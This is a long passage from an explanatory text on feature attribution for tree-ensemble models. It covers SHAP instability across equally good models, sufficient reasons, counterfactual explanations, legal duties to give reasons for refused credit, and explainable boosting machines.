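| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.99 |

The extra error is only about half a percent of the variance that the features can explain. An analyst who tolerates it must accept that the importance of $A$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.99. The separate ranges for $A$ and $B$ would be identical and wouldn't show that good models that rely more on one feature rely less on the other. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore plot the features' importances against each other for all good models. In a plot of $A$ against $B$, the models would form a downward-sloping band.

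Fisher and colleagues used their range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they examined models that predicted its scores fairly well and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

The Rashomon set also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives an example in which one feature's importance range was −0.1 to 0.33 on one resampled version of a dataset and 0.33 to 0.36 on another. The first range includes good models that don't use the feature, while the second implies that every good model relies on it. To address this, the paper combines the importances from many resampled datasets into a distribution. For boosted trees, nobody can list the whole Rashomon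 set, so analysts have to sample it by retraining. The range they find may be too narrow, because the training algorithm may never produce the most extreme good models.

A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if good models disagree about the order of two features. A faithful ranking puts features in the order of the model's own scores, a stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking has no ties. Suppose one model ranks the morning reading above the evening reading and another does the opposite. Any single ranking without ties must contradict one of them.

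The proof applies only if such a pair of models exists. One does exist when two features are interchangeable, because swapping their roles in one model gives another that is equally accurate. Correlation alone does not guarantee such a pair. When only one of the two features affected the outcome, every method ranked that feature first in all 50 runs, even at a correlation of 0.9.

The same paper predicts how unevenly boosting divides splits between two correlated features. Under simplifying assumptions, the feature that a model uses first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, which is 5.3 times as many at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. The formula greatly overstates the effect in XGBoost models, where the measured ratio ranged from 1.3 for trees of depth 3 to 2.5 for trees of depth 10. Even so, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

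### Different explanations of an unchanged model

Attributions can also change without retraining. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where repeated runs of the same procedure on the same case give substantially different explanations. To find the source, they varied one random seed for training the model and another for drawing the background dataset. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), while redrawing the 100 background rows caused more on the two larger ones (about 45,000 rows each).

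How serious this looks depends on the measure. If three features have attributions of 0.300, 0.101 and 0.100, a change of 0.001 in each of the last two can swap them. A report that lists the top two reasons would then give a different second reason, even though the attributions barely changed. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, Hwang and colleagues found that the numerical distance between two explanations almost never exceeded the reference level they used for random variation. But the top three features differed by more than the corresponding reference level in 10 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the background data were drawn. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

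They included XGBoost and random forests but explained all the models with methods that estimate SHAP values by sampling. TreeSHAP's explanation of an unchanged tree ensemble can change only if the background dataset changes, and only for interventional values. Saving the background rows with the model makes an explanation repeatable, but another equally reasonable background could still give a different top feature.

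### Average, combine, group or report a range?

Averaging over models is easy to carry out, but the number of models needed depends on how close two features are. If the average gap between their importances is $\Delta$ and the standard deviation of the gap across models is $\sigma$, the companion paper shows that keeping the risk of a reversed order below 5% takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

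models. For the largest perimeter and the largest area in the Breast Cancer data, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so this comes to 120 models. With 25 models, their order still flipped about 30% of the time. An analyst might reasonably call this a tie instead of training another 95 models.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the models' predictions first and then measuring importance once, for the combined model. They want to know how much a feature matters to the best possible predictor, so errors in the models matter as well as disagreement among them. Consider the importance score that retrains without a feature and records the rise in error. Averaging this score over ten weak models makes it less noisy, but it still reflects the errors of ten weak models. A combined model predicts better. Under squared error,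 and ignoring noise from the test data, combining $B$ models multiplies the error in the score by

$$c + \frac{1-c}{B}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by 45%.

Paillard and colleagues tried this on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, using ten LightGBM models to predict body mass index from proteins in the blood. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass were clearly important in the combined model, but their scores averaged across the individual models were hard to distinguish from zero. For permutation importance, explaining the combined model and averaging the individual models' scores differed little in theory and in experiments.

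Caraker and colleagues tested one boosted model with 2,000 trees, not an average of independently trained models, though they present their results as a challenge to explaining a single ensemble. For SHAP values, explaining such an average is largely the same as DASH's approach of averaging attributions. SHAP values add up across models as they do across trees, so DASH's averaged attributions equal those of a combined model that averages the selected models' outputs, provided the background and output scale are the same.

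Taking absolute values before averaging attributions across models can give a different result from taking them afterward. If a feature has an attribution of +4 in one model and −4 in another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 4. The 0 is the correct attribution for the combined model's prediction. The 4 shows that the individual models rely on the feature, though its effect is positive in one and negative in the other.

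Grouping near-duplicate features removes the need to split credit between them. If the two blood pressure readings are treated as one feature, a patient with two high readings gets +5 for blood pressure from either tree. Grouping also avoids mixed rows that pair one person's morning reading with another's evening reading. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes this approach and an alternative, the Owen value, which uses the groups but still gives each feature its own share. Under the Owen value, a reading that the model doesn't use still gets zero, so the two readings' shares can swap after retraining.

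It can be hard to decide which features belong in a group. Radius may be correlated with perimeter, and perimeter with a measure of shape that has little to do with radius. A group that is too broad also hides useful distinctions. For example, a hospital can't tell from a combined attribution whether it can stop taking the evening reading.

Reporting a range or a tie shows the uncertainty. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two features in the same group switched order in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and 3.7% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Ranking only pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap lowered the rate to 3.1% but left almost half the pairs unranked. Resampling the explained rows made no difference (18.8%) because it does not change the model.

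DASH's warning score is the variation in a feature's SHAP values across models divided by the feature's importance. Caraker and colleagues treat a high score for an important feature as a sign of correlation. But in their simulation, the score fell almost perfectly as importance rose, even when no features were correlated. Comparing how suspected near-duplicates rank across several retrained models is a more direct check.

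### Does an average explain the deployed model?

If a hospital uses the tree that splits on the morning reading, a patient's evening reading has no effect on her score. Averaging attributions over many retrained models might give each reading +2.5. This average fairly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is wrong about the model that scored her. The averaged attributions also add up to the models' average prediction, which may differ from the score she received.

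Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what a class of models learns, and they intend their averages for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. They also propose using DASH as an audit during validation, without changing the deployed model.

If a lender's deployed model relied on income to refuse an applicant, income is the correct reason to give, even if retraining could put debt ahead of it. Calling that reason a coin flip is therefore imprecise. The arbitrary part is the choice of that model over an equally accurate one, which might have produced a different reason or even an approval. An applicant could reasonably object to that choice, but replacing the model's actual reasons with reasons averaged across models would only hide it.

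A scientist looking for proteins related to body mass has no deployed model to explain, so an average or range of attributions over many models suits the question better than the attributions of a single trained model. An organisation that wants attributions to be both stable and faithful can deploy the combined model. The averaged SHAP values are then exact for the model in use, but every prediction requires running a dozen or more models.

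## Do attributions answer the questions people bring to them?

An attribution can be exact and stable without answering the reader's question. A developer may ask which features drive a model's output, a fraud analyst may ask which facts were enough to settle a case, and a rejected loan applicant may ask what to change before applying again. People often use the same bar chart of SHAP values to answer all three questions. It was arguably designed for the developer's question, but it was not designed for the other two.

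### Which features drive the output?

Attribution methods often rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers use insertion and deletion tests to compare the methods.

An insertion test starts with every feature unknown and reveals the features in order of their attributions, highest first. With a good ranking, the output rises quickly. A deletion test starts with the complete row and hides the features in the same order, so the output should fall quickly. In the version that Li and colleagues use in their work on TreeGrad-Ranker, the scores for a row with $M$ features are

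$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_x(\text{top } k), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_x(\text{bottom } k)$$

where $f_x$ is the value function and the features in brackets are the known ones. A high insertion score is good, and so is a low deletion score. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, ranking Cough first gives an insertion score of (50 + 90)/2 = 70 and a deletion score of (45 + 90)/2 = 67.5. Ranking Fever first swaps the two numbers, so both tests favour Cough, as SHAP values do.

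The tests can also conflict. Suppose a model adds 40 points if a patient has a fever, a cough or both, and 15 points for a headache, and that unknown features take their values from a background patient with no symptoms. For a patient with all three symptoms, the SHAP values are 20 for the fever, 20 for the cough and 15 for the headache.

| Order | Top feature known | Top two known | All known | Insertion | Deletion |
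|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, headache | 40 | 40 | 55 | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| Fever, headache, cough | 40 | 55 | 55 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The SHAP order does better on deletion, because it hides both the fever and the cough before the headache. The other order does better on insertion, because once the fever is known, the cough adds nothing. No order is best on both tests, so even for this tiny model there is no single answer to which features drive the output.

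The results also depend on how the test hides a feature. Lundberg and colleagues used three ways: replacing the value with the feature's average, replacing it with values from random training rows, and estimating it from the known features. Estimating the value avoids many of the impossible rows that the first two create, but they point out that it rewards methods for giving credit to correlated features. Attributions therefore tend to score better when their value function hides features in a similar way to the test.

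#### The 21-metric comparison

Lundberg and colleagues built 18 of their 21 metrics from tests of this kind. Each test ranks features by positive, negative or absolute attribution, keeps or removes the top-ranked ones, and hides features in one of the three ways. When the ranking uses absolute values, the test measures the model's accuracy instead of its output. The other three metrics are running time, local accuracy and whether the method guarantees consistency.

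They applied the metrics to eight explanation methods, three types of model and three datasets: the kidney disease data and two synthetic datasets. They averaged each keep-or-remove test over 100 test rows and ten models trained on different splits of the data. TreeSHAP performed best overall on all three datasets.

This is good evidence that TreeSHAP ranks features at least as well as the alternatives available in 2019. It is weaker evidence for the size of the advantage, because the published chart scales each metric between the worst and best method, which makes a small gap look large. SHAP values also have local accuracy and consistency by definition, so their results on two of the metrics were known in advance. None of the 21 metrics measures whether seeing the explanation helps a person understand the model better.

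#### Rankings built for the test

TreeGrad-Ranker, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, drops the Shapley formula and searches for a ranking that does well on insertion and deletion together. Li and colleagues argue that this is close to finding the set of features $S$ that maximises

$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f_x(S) - f_x(N\setminus S)\big]$$

so that the output is high when only the features in $S$ are known and low when only the others are.

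Li and colleagues prove that attributions can be a poor guide to this goal. Their proof covers SHAP values and every other linear method, meaning any method whose attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the separate attributions. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which no test based on the attributions can reliably tell which has the higher $D$. The test's worst-case success rates for the two possible answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. This happens because ten features, for example, have 1,024 payoffs, and ten attributions can't preserve all the differences among them. The theorem only rules out reliable answers to some comparisons in the worst case, and SHAP values may still get most comparisons right in practice. The paper's description of linear methods as "no better than random" at the task is therefore stronger than what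 it proves.

TreeGrad-Ranker gives each feature a probability of being known, starting at one half. It calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the average $D$, adjusts the probabilities to increase that average, and repeats this up to 100 times. A feature's score is its average effect over all the steps. After one step, the scores are the Banzhaf values. Later steps depend on the whole model, so the scores are no longer linear, and they may not add up to the prediction.

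Li and colleagues tested TreeGrad-Ranker on nine datasets, explaining 200 randomly chosen rows for each model. They compared it with Banzhaf values, a greedy search and nine Shapley-type values that weight subset sizes differently, including the ordinary Shapley value. For single decision trees, TreeGrad-Ranker was clearly better on insertion, even against a competitor that used the best Shapley-type value for each row. According to the results section, it was only competitive on deletion, although the abstract reports a significant advantage on both tests.

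They also ran the method on boosted models, but these had just five trees each. The boosted model predicted worse than a single tree on all three regression datasets, and on one it explained 61% of the variance, compared with 90% for the single tree. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about well-trained ensembles with hundreds of trees. They do show that a developer who wants a short list of features that pushes the output as high as possible can do better than sorting by SHAP value. However, the method's scores can't replace SHAP values for dividing a prediction into parts that add up.

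### Which features were enough to fix the decision?

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose present values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped. Formally, a set $S$ guarantees the class $c$ of row $x$ if

$$\text{for every row } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S, \quad \mathrm{class}(x') = c$$

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside it does the same. The research literature also calls this an abductive explanation. In Model A, a patient with both symptoms has one sufficient reason for her score of 80, which contains both symptoms. A patient with neither has two sufficient reasons for her score of 0: the missing fever and the missing cough, each of which is enough alone.

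A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. A patient with a fever but no cough also scores 0 in Model A, and the missing cough alone guarantees that score. Her fever is irrelevant in this sense, yet its SHAP value is +10.

#### An irrelevant feature with the top score

In her case the cough still gets the larger score, at −30. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have shown that the order of the scores can also be wrong. Their paper *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that we can recast as a fraud check. The tree flags a payment if the account is new and exactly one of three warning signs is present. All 16 combinations are equally common, and three of them lead to a flag, so the base value is 3/16.

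The tree does not flag a payment from a new account with no warning signs. The absence of all three signs is the only sufficient reason for this decision, because the tree never flags a payment without a sign, whether the account is new or old. The account's age is therefore irrelevant, yet it has the largest SHAP value in magnitude, at +0.172 compared with −0.120 for each absent sign.

If we learn first that the account is new, the chance of a flag rises by 3/16, from 3/16 to 3/8. If we learn it after one or two signs are known to be missing, the chance rises by 1/4. If we learn it last, the chance doesn't change. The score is the average over the four positions, (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 0.172. The new account therefore gets credit for how much it would have raised the chance of a flag while signs were still unknown.

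A relevant feature can also score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a two-feature regression tree.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, $X_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of $X_2$. But learning $X_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after $X_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets the entire 0.25.

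#### How serious is the mismatch?

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute score than a relevant one. In 1.9%, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with the largest absolute score. These percentages sound high partly because each function has 16 inputs, and a failure on any one of them counts. The figures are at most 10% and 0.16% when counted by input instead of by function. They also cover all possible non-constant functions, most of which don't resemble a model trained on real data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open how common they are.

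A defender of SHAP values can reply that they were never meant to identify sufficient reasons. They divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction across the features, and a new account does make a flag more likely until the warning signs are known. One version of this defence relies on the direction of each score, since the new account pushed the output up and the missing warning signs pushed it down by more. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because the account's age does not fix the output at 0, and changing the age alone could not change the output.

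The examples prove that a SHAP ranking doesn't reliably show which facts settled a decision, although many readers of bar charts assume it does. They don't prove that SHAP values misstate how a prediction differs from the average, so "refutation" is too strong a word.

A set of features is not a sufficient reason if a single row with the same values for those features gets a different decision, even if that row describes a patient who could never exist. In data with many such rows, a sufficient reason may have to list features that make no difference to any real case.

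#### Changing the payoff

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) now trace the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. They replace that function with one that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the fraud check, each missing sign then gets 1/3 and the new account gets 0. In the regression tree, $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it to a set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction never produces one that does.

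*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes another family of scores that originated in work on explaining database queries.

Unlike SHAP values, the repaired scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much, because they add up to 1 whatever the prediction is. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, $X_2 = 1$ would also be enough to guarantee the regression tree's output, and both features would get 1/2.

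#### Exact reasons for boosted trees

Finding one sufficient reason is simple in outline. The procedure starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any values of the released features could change the class, and if so, it fixes the latest feature again. The features still fixed after one pass form a sufficient reason. The mortality model would need 79 checks, and releasing the features in a different order could lead to a different reason.

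Checking whether one feature value is a sufficient reason for a decision can be easy. The two boosted trees for hospital stays predicted 12.5 days for a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 160. Suppose the hospital reserves a bed for anyone with a prediction above 10 days. The model starts at 10, the first tree adds 1.5 for older patients and subtracts 1.5 for younger ones, and the second adds or subtracts 1 depending on blood pressure. With only her age fixed, the lowest possible prediction is 10 + 1.5 − 1 = 10.5, so her age is a sufficient reason for the bed. With only her blood pressure fixed, the prediction could fall to 10 − 1.5 + 1 = 9.5, so her blood pressure is not a sufficient reason.

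The same shortcut works for larger ensembles, where one adds up the lowest leaf value that the fixed features allow in each tree. If the total is still above the cut-off, the features are certainly sufficient. Otherwise the answer is uncertain, because the lowest leaf of one tree may require a blood pressure below 130 while that of another requires one above 150, and no patient could reach both.

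Settling such cases requires searching for a consistent combination of leaves. A solver can do this once the thresholds and leaves are written as logical constraints, and it either finds a contradictory row or proves that none exists. Bassan and colleagues' hardness result for voting ensembles also applies to boosting, because a sum of trees that output 0 or 1 is a vote count. Some boosted models will therefore be too hard for any known method.

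The search can still be feasible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers for one major class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but that scale remains an important challenge. A user can also set a time limit and keep a feature fixed whenever the solver reaches it. The resulting set still guarantees the decision, but may include features it doesn't need. Choosing the features with the largest SHAP values gives no comparable guarantee.

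### What would change the decision?

The feature with the most negative attribution may be the wrong one for a rejected applicant to work on, though it is a reasonable guess. In the regression tree above, changing $X_1$ from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing $X_2$ would do nothing, but the attributions are 0 for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$.

Attributions also don't measure how hard a feature is to change. Suppose a lender's model adds up a separate effect for each feature, and an applicant's score is 0.4 below the cut-off in log-odds. Her income has an attribution of −1.0, her short credit history −0.6 and her card balance −0.3. Raising her income enough to matter would take years, and only time can lengthen her history. Her card balance is the only one of the three she could change this month. It is $100 above a threshold, and being below that threshold adds 0.5 to the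 score. Because 60% of applicants are below it, the average applicant gets 0.3 more than she does, which is why her attribution is −0.3. Paying off $100 would add the full 0.5 and get the loan approved, even though card balance has the smallest of the three attributions.

#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly. It describes a change to the row that would lead to a different decision, usually the smallest or easiest one:

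$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{such that}\quad F(x') \ge t,\quad x' \in \mathcal{A}$$

Here $t$ is the cut-off and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed changes, which might exclude becoming younger or having more years of credit history than of adult life. The result is a statement such as "the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's card balance had been $100 lower".

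Methods that follow the slope of the output work for neural networks but are of little use for trees, whose output is flat between thresholds. The thresholds do, however, allow an exact search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. That change always ends just across one or more thresholds, so a solver only has to choose one leaf in each tree such that a single row can reach them all. Vidal and Ferry include the search for minimal, plausible and actionable explanations among the tasks that suit such solvers.

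A counterfactual, meaning a minimal set of feature changes that alters the decision, must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any reason left unchanged would still guarantee the old decision. In Model A, the patient with both symptoms has one sufficient reason, made up of both features, so losing either symptom would change her score. The patient with neither symptom has two sufficient reasons, one for each missing symptom, so her score would change only if she gained both.

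The explanation depends on how the search measures the difficulty of each change. If a $1,000 change in income counts as much as a $1,000 change in card balance, the search may suggest different changes than it would if income were treated as harder to change. Several options may also be equally difficult by that measure. As in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, a lower predicted risk doesn't necessarily mean that the applicant is more likely to repay. The lender could also retrain the model before she reapplies.

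#### What the impossibility theorem proves

Attributions can fail to show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. The main result of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that are linear and whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, as SHAP values do. If the model could be any member of a reasonably rich class, no rule that uses only these attributions can beat random guessing on this and certain other questions about how the model behaves near a given row.

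Two models with a single feature show the idea. Each gives a risk score at four equally common blood pressures.

| Blood pressure | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Model D | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

A patient at 140 scores 30 in both models, 5 above the average. Blood pressure is the only feature, so its attribution must be +5 in each. But lowering her blood pressure to 120 would cut her score to 10 in Model C and raise it to 50 in Model D. Someone who sees only the +5 can't tell which model produced it. A boosted ensemble could represent either model.

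The theorem doesn't show that attributions are meaningless or that they usually point the wrong way. If someone already knows that risk rises steadily with blood pressure in the model, the direction is not in doubt. The practical lesson is to evaluate the model at changed values, which Bilodeau and colleagues find can work better than inferring the answer from attributions. For a tree ensemble, this can give an exact answer, because one evaluation between each pair of neighbouring thresholds on blood pressure shows how the patient's score would respond to any change in that feature alone.

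### Do people make better decisions?

None of the tests so far involves a person making a decision. Even the 34-person study of Model A compared attributions only with human intuition.

Analysts' trust in a model and agreement with it are poor measures of how well they decide. Suppose a fraud model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Analysts who see only its verdict follow it in 72 of the 80 cases it gets right and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. They overrule the other 12 errors, so they decide 84 cases correctly. When they also see attributions, they follow the model in 76 of the cases it gets right and 16 of those it gets wrong. Their agreement with the model rises from 80% to 92%, and they might well report trusting it more in a survey. But they now decide only 80 cases correctly, because plausible reasons made the model's errors more convincing.

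A useful study therefore compares three groups: people who see only the case, people who also see the prediction, and people who see the case, the prediction and its attributions. Without the second group, any benefit of the prediction may look like a benefit of the explanation. The cases need known outcomes and must include enough of the model's errors to show whether people catch them. A fourth group that sees a chart of shuffled attributions would show whether the chart's content matters or only its presence. The results would still apply only to similar tasks. Fraud analysts who review hundreds of payments a day may use a chart to save time, whereas a doctor may use it to check whether the model has missed something.

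### Reasons for a refused loan

In US lending, attributions can appear in a letter to the applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, presents attributions as one way to find the factor that contributed most.

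The lender computes attributions for the refused applicant, keeps the ones that counted against her, combines closely related features and translates the largest into phrases such as "credit card balance too high". According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to factors the lender used. This favours interventional over conditional values, because conditional values can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores.

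The choice of background dataset can change which reason comes first. For traditional scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other compares them with the average for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, just approved | Shortfall, all | Shortfall, just approved |
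|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Card balance | 15 | 27 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| Credit history | 20 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 5 |

Her main problem is income when she is compared with all applicants, but card balance when she is compared with those who just passed. If a model adds up separate effects, these shortfalls equal the interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, using the same two groups as background datasets. Both answers are correct for their comparison, but the comparison with the just-approved group is closer to what most applicants want to know, because it shows how they differ from people who got the loan.

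The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. A 2023 circular added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual one. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance. But Regulation B's commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would have led to approval, so a letter can meet the duty without giving the applicant a useful next step.

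EU law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, so printing all the trees of a boosted model would not be either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that considers the details a trade secret must submit them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

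Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right covers most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Under Article 86, the organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. SHAP values can help explain the model's role. If a loan officer also considered a missing document or overruled the score, the explanation must include that too, and no attribution method can provide this information.

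## How much accuracy does a transparent model give up?

Feature attribution helps explain models that people can't read directly. The alternative is to train a model they can read, and the usual objection is that it will predict less accurately. The loss in accuracy depends on the type of readable model and the model it is compared with. Linear models often lose a lot of accuracy on tabular data, while boosted models built only from functions of one or two features lose much less, and on some datasets none.

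### The case for reading and the case for explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often unnecessary. She holds that interpretable models can match opaque ones in many high-stakes settings, according to Krishnamoorthy's summary in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026). Rudin also distrusts explanations added after a model is built, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* and count SHAP among the methods that only approximate the model.

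That objection needs adjusting for tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP's values are exact once someone has chosen a value function. But they leave things out, such as whether two features interact. A model that people can read directly doesn't have this problem and needs no value function. The Rashomon set offers some reason to expect that such a model exists, because if many different models predict a dataset equally well, one of them may be simple.

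Lundberg and colleagues argue for flexible models. On their three medical datasets, boosted trees predicted better than both linear models and neural networks. They also argue that a simple model whose form doesn't fit the data can give a worse picture of it than a complicated model with a good explanation.

They support this with a simulation. They took the real measurements from the mortality data but replaced the outcome with an invented risk that depended only on age and BMI:

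$$\text{log-odds} = a(\text{age}) + (1-p)\,l(\text{BMI}) + p\,u(\text{BMI})$$

Here $a$ and $l$ are straight lines and $u$ is a U-shaped curve, lowest at the average BMI. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gave eleven datasets, from a fully linear relationship to one in which very thin and very heavy people were both at high risk. Age always had twice the range of BMI. For each dataset, the researchers tuned boosted trees and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, then added up the absolute SHAP values of every feature except age and BMI. This sum would be zero for a model that had learned the true relationship.

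The trees predicted better than the linear model except when the relationship was close to linear. As $p$ rose, the linear model put more weight on features that had no effect, while the trees relied on age and BMI throughout.

To see why, suppose five people have BMIs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, measured from the average, and their risks are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear model gives BMI no weight. Now suppose a blood marker that doesn't affect risk happens to be 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 in the same people. Its correlation with risk is 0.96, so the linear model gives weight to the marker and still none to BMI. In Lundberg and colleagues' simulation, the extra features raised the linear model's accuracy only slightly but received much of its weight.

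The coefficients would still accurately describe the linear model. They would mislead only readers who took them as evidence about health, as people in medicine often want to do. The simulation is a good argument against linear models, but it provides little evidence about other readable models, because the invented risk is the sum of a curve for age and a curve for BMI, and some readable models have exactly this form.

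### Explainable boosting machines

The best known is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. Its prediction, in log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome, is

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_i$ is a function of one feature, and $P$ is a short list of pairs. Without the pairs, this is a generalized additive model, which statisticians have used since the 1980s.

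*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes a training algorithm that takes the features in turn. It fits a shallow tree to the current errors using only the first feature, adds a fraction of that tree to the model, and moves on to the second feature. After the last feature, it starts again with the first. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature are then combined into a single lookup table. The algorithm repeats this procedure on different subsamples of the rows and averages the tables.

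The four hospital patients from the start suit such a model. The first two trees split on age and on blood pressure, and each removed half of the remaining difference. Further rounds would keep halving it until age added 3 days at 70 and subtracted 3 at 40, and blood pressure added 2 days at 160 and subtracted 2 at 120. Starting from 10 days, these four numbers reproduce the stays of 5, 9, 11 and 15 days. Even a thousand trees of this kind would reduce to the same two small tables, one for age and one for blood pressure.

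Model B also needs a pairwise term. The best additive model gives 70 points to a patient with both symptoms, 20 for a fever alone, 30 for a cough alone and −20 for neither, and each of these scores is off by 20 points. Adding a table for Fever and Cough together corrects all four errors.

A dataset like the mortality data has thousands of feature pairs, so an EBM includes only some of them. Training first fits the single-feature functions. An algorithm called FAST then estimates how much each pair would reduce the remaining error, and training adds functions for the pairs with the largest estimated reductions. Users set the number of pairs, and Liyanage and Thayasivam considered between 0 and 10.

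Krishnamoorthy's experiments give little support to his suspicion that this selection gives low priority to features that matter only in combination. In a simulated dataset with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 features, the EBM had an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.870 for LightGBM. A likely reason is that FAST evaluates both features of a pair together, while an ordinary tree has to split on one before it can benefit from the other, and that first split brings almost no gain.

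The finished model consists of a stepped curve for each feature and a heatmap for each pair. To explain a prediction, one reads the height of each curve and the colour of each heatmap at the patient's values. The model adds up these same numbers to produce its output.

#### What is still hard to read

An EBM of the mortality data would have up to 79 curves, plus the heatmaps. EBMs can also contain more numbers than boosted trees. On the 24 real datasets in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the average EBM had 2,278 table cells, while the average XGBoost model had 1,674 leaves. An EBM is easier to read because of how it arranges its numbers. A reader can take in 200 cells of an age curve at a glance because neighbouring cells refer to neighbouring ages, whereas 200 leaves from different trees have no such order.

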